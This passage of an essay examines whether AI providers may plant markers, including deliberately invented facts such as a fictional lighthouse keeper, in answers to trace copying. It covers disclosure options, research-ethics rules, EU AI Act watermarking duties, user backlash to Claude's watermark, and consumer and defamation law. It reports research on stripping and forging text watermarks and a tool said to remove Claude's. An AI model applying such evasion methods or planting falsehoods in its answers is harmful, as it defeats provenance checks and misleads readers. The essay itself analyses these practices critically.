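The test is harder to apply when there is no agreed measure of quality. Suppose a teacher asks for one true story about lighthouse life to read to a class of nine-year-olds. The story about the cow is funny and the one about the shipwreck is exciting, and two good teachers might disagree about which is better. The provider might say they are equally good, but its opinion should not count for much because it has an interest in using the story it can trace.

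It could ask independent teachers to compare the stories without telling them which one is the marker, but a small trial would not settle the matter. If 100 teachers split evenly, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to one point would take nearly 10,000 teachers. A more practical safeguard is to have one team list, before anyone thinks about tracing, the stories it would be happy to give any class. The tracing team would then choose only from that list, so the cow would be included because someone thought children would enjoy it.

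A choice that is fair to each teacher can still be a poor one for teachers as a group. If 10,000 teachers ask and the assistant gives them all the story about the cow, no class gets a worse story, but all 10,000 classes learn the same one and none hears about the shipwreck. Testing one user at a time will not reveal this problem. The provider could rotate several equally good stories to keep the variety, but each story would then be rarer and take longer to show up in a count of what people retell.

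## What disclosure and consent would require

Users have less reason to object if the provider tells them that it plants markers in its answers. How much it can disclose without making a marker useless depends on the type of marker. The provider can tell everyone about a hidden pattern in word choice and the pattern will still work, but a made-up detail, such as an invented lighthouse keeper, works only while people believe it.

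### Four levels of disclosure

At a minimum, a provider could publish a general notice, perhaps in its terms of use, that some answers contain markers. It could also publish its method and keep only the key or the list of invented names secret. It could put a notice on each marked answer. Once it had finished tracing, it could publish a list of everything it had planted.

| Disclosure | False marker | True distinctive marker | Statistical watermark |
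|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | Works, but readers don't know what to doubt | Works | Works |
| Public method, secret key or list | Works less well, because copiers know what to look for | Works less well, for the same reason | Works |
| Notice on the marked answer | Mostly fails | Works against careless copiers | Works against careless copiers |
| Later list of planted details | Works until the list appears | Works until the list appears | Works unless the provider releases the key |

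A general notice is easy for the provider to give, but it does little to help someone reading the lighthouse's history. If one detail in 1,000 is invented, the reader has no more reason to doubt the keeper's name than the date of the shipwreck. The notice does let people choose a different assistant if it is specific enough. "Our answers may contain provenance signals" would cover both a watermark and an invented name like Amos Tredwick, and most people would assume it meant something harmless. An honest provider would have to say that it deliberately puts false statements in some answers.

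Publishing the method does not defeat a watermark, because a copier who knows the method still lacks the key. Anthropic had not explained its method when it announced Claude's watermark in August 2026, so United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* had to infer it from earlier research. Anthropic has since described the method, and the watermark remains in use.

However, a secret key does not fully protect a watermark. United Nations University cites researchers at ETH Zurich who sent many questions to watermarked models and learned enough about the patterns to remove them from AI text. They could also forge the patterns in text that people had written, which could make an honest writer appear to have used AI. The researchers succeeded more than 80% of the time, for less than $50. They presented this work in 2024, so it concerned older designs and may not apply to Claude's.

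If a provider publishes its method for planting false markers, distillers learn where to look. For example, if it says that it adds invented people to local histories, a distiller can ask another company's model the same questions and delete any name that only one model gives. The distiller can automate this for a million answers. A tourist could make the same comparison, but would have to know about the notice and check the names by hand.

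A notice on the marked answer would help readers much more than a general notice. Suppose it states that one of the 20 details in the lighthouse's history is invented. Each detail then has a 5% chance of being false, and a reader who spends two minutes checking each one will find the false one in about 21 minutes on average, compared with about 33 hours under the general notice.

But distillers see the notice too. If the provider marks 1% of its answers, a distiller can discard every answer with a notice and lose only 1% of its data. The provider could confuse distillers by putting the same notice on 99 unmarked answers for every marked one. Each detail in a labelled answer would then have a 0.05% chance of being false, and readers again wouldn't know what to doubt. Better wording can't solve this, because anything that helps a reader find the invented detail also helps a distiller delete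 it.

True markers do not create this conflict. The provider could state under the answer that it chose the story about the cow partly to recognise copies. This would remove the objection that readers can't see why the story is there, and they would have nothing to check. A copier who read this might substitute another story, so the marker would catch fewer people.

Publishing a list afterwards is the only level of disclosure that gives readers of a false marker the correct information and still lets the provider trace something first. To show that it had not made the list up later, the provider could publish a hash of each name at the start. A hash is a short code computed from text, and changing one letter produces a different code. Anyone could later recompute the codes and confirm that the provider had chosen the names before it found them in a leaflet. The provider would need to add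 a long random string to each name before hashing it, because otherwise a copier could try all million combinations of 1,000 forenames and 1,000 surnames within seconds and see which matched. Readers would still have to trust that the provider had published a hash for every name it planted.

### The rules for deceiving people in research

Psychologists have long misled people in experiments, and they have rules for doing so. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study has significant value and no effective method without deception is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

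The Common Rule, which governs research on people that US federal agencies fund or conduct, deals with consent. An ethics board can let researchers proceed without it if they meet these conditions:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk
- they could not practicably do the study without the waiver
- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably use it in another form
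- the waiver does not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare
- they give participants further information afterwards where appropriate.

Neither set of rules normally binds an AI company that uses its own money to study its own users. In January 2012, for example, Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, to test whether moods spread between people. The published study treated acceptance of the site's data policy as consent. The journal later printed an expression of concern that users might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out, though it accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. A provider that relied on a general notice about markers would be claiming the same kind of consent.

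The rules are still a useful standard, and the requirement to look for an honest method excludes many false markers. A provider that wants to know how often people retell its answers can include obscure true stories and count how often they reappear. An invented keeper would be easier to justify if the provider needed to trace one particular text, but such tracing is usually done for enforcement, and its scientific value is hard to see.

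The minimal risk requirement is easier to satisfy. The Common Rule compares a study's risks with those that people ordinarily meet in daily life, and people hear wrong trivia every day. On the earlier estimate, each reader of the lighthouse's history has a one in 20,000 chance of using the false name in a decision. But a board that considers only one reader's risk could overlook the 50 people in a million who would use it. To apply the test, researchers also need to know roughly what participants will do with the information, and a provider doesn't know this.

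Debriefing is the hardest requirement to meet. A psychologist can explain the deception before the participant leaves the laboratory, but a provider would have to find people who had closed their accounts or had used the assistant through another company's app. Keeping a list of who received which marker would create the privacy risk described earlier. The provider could reduce that risk by adding the correction to the saved conversation, but many users would never return to see it.

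Even a perfect debriefing of users would miss most of the people who had read the false name. If one marked answer in 1,000 ends up in a publication with 2,000 readers, as assumed earlier, a million marked answers would reach two million people besides the users. Those readers were not participants in the study, so they could not withdraw from it. Letting a user withdraw their data would also have no effect on a leaflet that had already been handed out.

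A provider could ask for volunteers instead. US regulations exempt some brief, harmless behavioural studies from the full rules. If such a study involves deception, participants must agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them about its nature or purpose. The provider could similarly invite people to accept invented details in some of their history answers for three months. This would be real consent, although the volunteers would probably check names more often than other users.

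The volunteers' readers would not have consented. If 10,000 volunteers each received one marked answer, about ten answers would end up in publications, with 20,000 readers in total. The provider could ask volunteers to keep the answers to themselves, but then it could not study how facts spread. A volunteer panel also would not catch copiers, because they would have no reason to join it.

### What EU law requires

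Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect their artificial origin. It does not require users' consent. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the law firm Faegre Drinker reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

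The article does not require providers to mark output when the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Of the article's exceptions, this one matters most to ordinary writers. It is included in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the article's first five paragraphs in Italian.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed guide, written by independent experts and published on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign has to convince the authorities that its own measures are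 adequate.

The European Commission also prepared guidelines on the scope of Article 50. It approved their content in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (20 July 2026), but said they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations into all EU languages were ready.

Providers that sign the Code must put an imperceptible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and offer a way to detect it. This covers a 200-word history of the lighthouse but not a two-sentence answer about its keeper. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that plain text can't carry metadata (information attached to a file), so a watermark alone is enough.

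An invented name like Amos Tredwick could not serve as a watermark under the Code, because watermarks must be imperceptible to people and anyone can read the name. The provider would also have to put an invention in practically every answer of more than 200 tokens to make its text reliably detectable this way. So a provider can't claim that European law forces it to plant falsehoods.

Article 50 does not forbid it from planting them either. The article concerns whether people can find out that a text came from AI, and a false text can meet that standard. Bontcheva and colleagues similarly say that the visible labels required on deepfakes and some published text are meant to show artificial origin, not trustworthiness. A label reading "AI-generated" beside the history would therefore not disclose that someone had invented the keeper.

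The Code also does not require a visible notice on each watermarked chat answer. It only encourages providers to offer a label that users can add themselves. Of the four levels, the Code mostly requires a way to check for the mark, and it leaves users to discover that the mark exists.

Under a separate rule, organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A history of a lighthouse may not count as a matter of public interest, but an article about dangerous currents near it probably would. If an editor missed a planted detail in that article, they would have taken responsibility for an error the provider had inserted deliberately.

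#### Markers that trace a person

Article 50(2) is about whether a machine produced the text. It does not require a provider to record who requested the text, so the provider can't cite the article to justify giving each user a different marker.

The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues makes it unattractive to put a per-user marker in a watermark, because the provider must include any additional information the watermark contains in the detection result. A newspaper that checked a leaked reply would therefore see any account number hidden in the watermark, even if only the provider could link the number to a name. But the Code does not explicitly ban per-user markers outside the watermark. A provider could watermark the history as the law requires and still name a different keeper in each reader's copy.

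The rules on stored answers are more protective. Keeping a copy of every output is an honest alternative to planting markers. The first draft of the Code required such logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), but the final version makes it optional. Providers that choose it must let users see the logging policy and control what is stored and for how long, and must respect the protection of journalists' sources. They must also delete logs containing outputs as soon as they have served their purpose. A provider that secretly kept every answer for years in case a copy turned up would have trouble meeting these conditions.

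File metadata could also identify someone by accident. The Code encourages providers to record when they generated a file. If a service produces 100 million files a day, a timestamp accurate to the second narrows the search to about 1,160 files, and one accurate to the millisecond narrows it to about one. Anyone with the provider's request records could then find the account that requested the file.

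WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, complained that the second draft's metadata rule had no privacy protection of its own. It argued that general data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. Under the final Code, providers should leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. If they include it, the Code again refers them to data protection law, so it addresses only part of the complaint.

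The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills most of this gap for markers that trace people. A code that a provider can link to an account is personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis for using it and must tell people why it does so. If the provider relies on its own legitimate interests, users can object, and it must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. A provider may well have compelling grounds to trace a suspected distiller. It would have more difficulty justifying the tracing of an ordinary user, such as a tourist who copies a lighthouse's history.

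### How users received an announced watermark

Some users were furious when Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026, even though the company said the mark was harmless and had a legal reason to use it. Business Insider, cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*, reported that dozens of people had posted on X about cancelling their subscriptions. One was Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic who uses AI for code reviews and translations. He worried that a mark on his clients' work could raise questions about authorship or trigger penalties in his contracts.

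Dozens of posts are few for a service this size, and people who announce a cancellation are not typical users. Edwards (2026) observes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that Google had done something very similar almost three years earlier without a comparable reaction, and she finds the difference strange. One possible reason is that the public had since grown more hostile to AI writing, so a mark could do more damage to a reputation.

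Anthropic told users about the watermark but gave them little choice. It applies the watermark to all text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, and has announced no way to opt out. An opt-out would be hard to reconcile with EU law, and the people most eager to use it would include those who wanted to pass AI text off as their own. Outside the EU, Anthropic chose to mark everyone's text. United Nations University suggests the company probably found one worldwide system simpler and cheaper than two.

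Guillaume Meyer, a developer who objected to the way Claude applies its watermark, released a tool that he says removes it. Edwards thinks Meyer has not broken the AI Act, whose marking duties fall on providers, though he may have broken Anthropic's terms of use. She expects ordinary people to accept automatic marks while unscrupulous people evade them. As a result, only people who know about such unofficial tools can opt out.

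Much of the anger concerned text that Claude had only edited. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in the US state of Georgia, said he had cancelled partly because Claude's edits could leave a mark on his own writing. Edwards defends Anthropic on this point. The exception for standard editing allows providers to leave such text unmarked, but does not forbid them to mark it. She argues that watermarks would do little to alert readers if the law allowed them only on text made entirely by AI.

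The size of the problem depends on how much Claude rewrites. Some Slashdot commenters pointed out that correcting a single typo leaves no room for a watermark. The watermark should be weak when Claude returns nearly all of a document unchanged, because it chooses few of the words, but it could be as strong as in an answer written from scratch if Claude rephrases every sentence. A writer who asks Claude to "improve" an essay will often not know how much it has changed.

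Most writers also can't check whether their text contains the watermark. Anthropic has limited its watermark detector to a private preview for organisations such as regulators, media, researchers and schools, and for companies that must check their own output under the Act. The Code permits this restriction only until better methods exist, because detection in plain text can give misleading results. For now, a university may be able to check a student's essay for the watermark, but the student can't do so before submitting it, even if they have read about the watermark.

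United Nations University points out that the professor or hiring manager who acts on a detection result may never read Anthropic's help pages, which explain that a mark does not prove who wrote a text. Anthropic could print this warning in every detection result without weakening the watermark.

#### OpenAI's earlier survey

OpenAI had evidence in April 2023 that watermarking could put off some ChatGPT users. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on two surveys the company ran that month. In one, people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

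The two results are compatible, since people may want to know when others have used AI and still dislike a mark on their own work. The surveys also recorded what people said they would do, and the share who would actually leave may be far below 30%.

At the time, OpenAI had working prototypes but had not released them. Willison argued that watermarks would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping cheats, who could switch to another model. The EU has since removed much of that disadvantage by imposing the duty on competitors too. Slashdot reports that by August 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies committed to the Code, and that OpenAI was already using Google's SynthID to mark images and audio. In October OpenAI added its text watermark, textGrain. The surveys help explain why OpenAI hesitated earlier, but its policy has since changed.

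Neither these surveys nor the reaction to Claude's watermark shows what people think of planted falsehoods. But some customers left because of a marker that contained nothing false, so a notice that the provider plants invented facts would probably drive away more of them. A provider that expected this would have a motive to keep its notice vague.

### Whether a disclaimer covers a known falsehood

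A vague notice would give the provider little legal protection. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. The provider's stronger defence would be that the marker was immaterial, because the name of a Victorian keeper, Amos Tredwick, probably would not by itself affect anyone's decision to subscribe.

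The FTC could reply that the deception concerns the service as a whole. Many people would want to know, before paying for an assistant, that some of its answers include deliberate falsehoods. The FTC also presumes that an omission is material when the seller knew that ordinary customers would need the missing information to judge the product. The usual warning that the assistant "can make mistakes" does not disclose that some falsehoods are deliberate.

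A prominent notice admitting the practice would be a better defence, since subscribers would know what they were buying. EU consumer law prohibits misleading omissions, and DLA Piper notes that it applies alongside Article 50 of the AI Act. A provider could therefore mark every answer correctly under the Act and still face a claim for misleading its customers.

If a planted detail injures someone, the provider also loses a defence that publishers have used successfully. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify mushrooms they picked and ate. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. That reasoning would not help a provider that planted a false drug dose, because it would already know the dose was wrong. Courts are also generally unwilling to let a company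 use a contract to escape liability for its own deliberate fraud.

The defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* shows why knowledge matters. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI, and a Georgia trial court ruled for the company in May 2025.

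The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the story as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that the story was untrue. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss. Because he was a public figure for these purposes, he also had to show "actual malice", which in American law means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up, but the court held that knowing that errors were possible was different from knowing that this statement was false.

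A provider that planted the statement would lose that argument, because its own records would show that it knew which sentence was false and when it knew. Its general warnings would also be less persuasive, because it would have designed the sentence to convince even readers whom those warnings had made suspicious. The ruling comes from one trial court and does not bind other courts, but the actual malice requirement for public figures is settled law.

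Amos Tredwick creates little risk of a defamation suit because he never existed, and in England and most of the United States nobody can sue for defamation of the dead. But an invented name may belong to a living person. In 1908 an English newspaper ran a humorous sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A barrister of the same name sued. The paper said it had made the churchwarden up, but the barrister's friends testified that they had thought the article was about him, and he won £1,750. The House of Lords upheld the award in December 1909.

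American law would now require some fault on the publisher's part, and few readers would mistake a living Tredwick for a man who tended a lamp in the 1870s. But a provider that gave each of 10 million users a different realistic name would use the names of many living people. In answers about current events, it could name some of them as the treasurer who resigned or the doctor under investigation. Users might agree to planted falsehoods by accepting the terms of use, but their agreement would not protect the provider from the people named, who may never have used the assistant.
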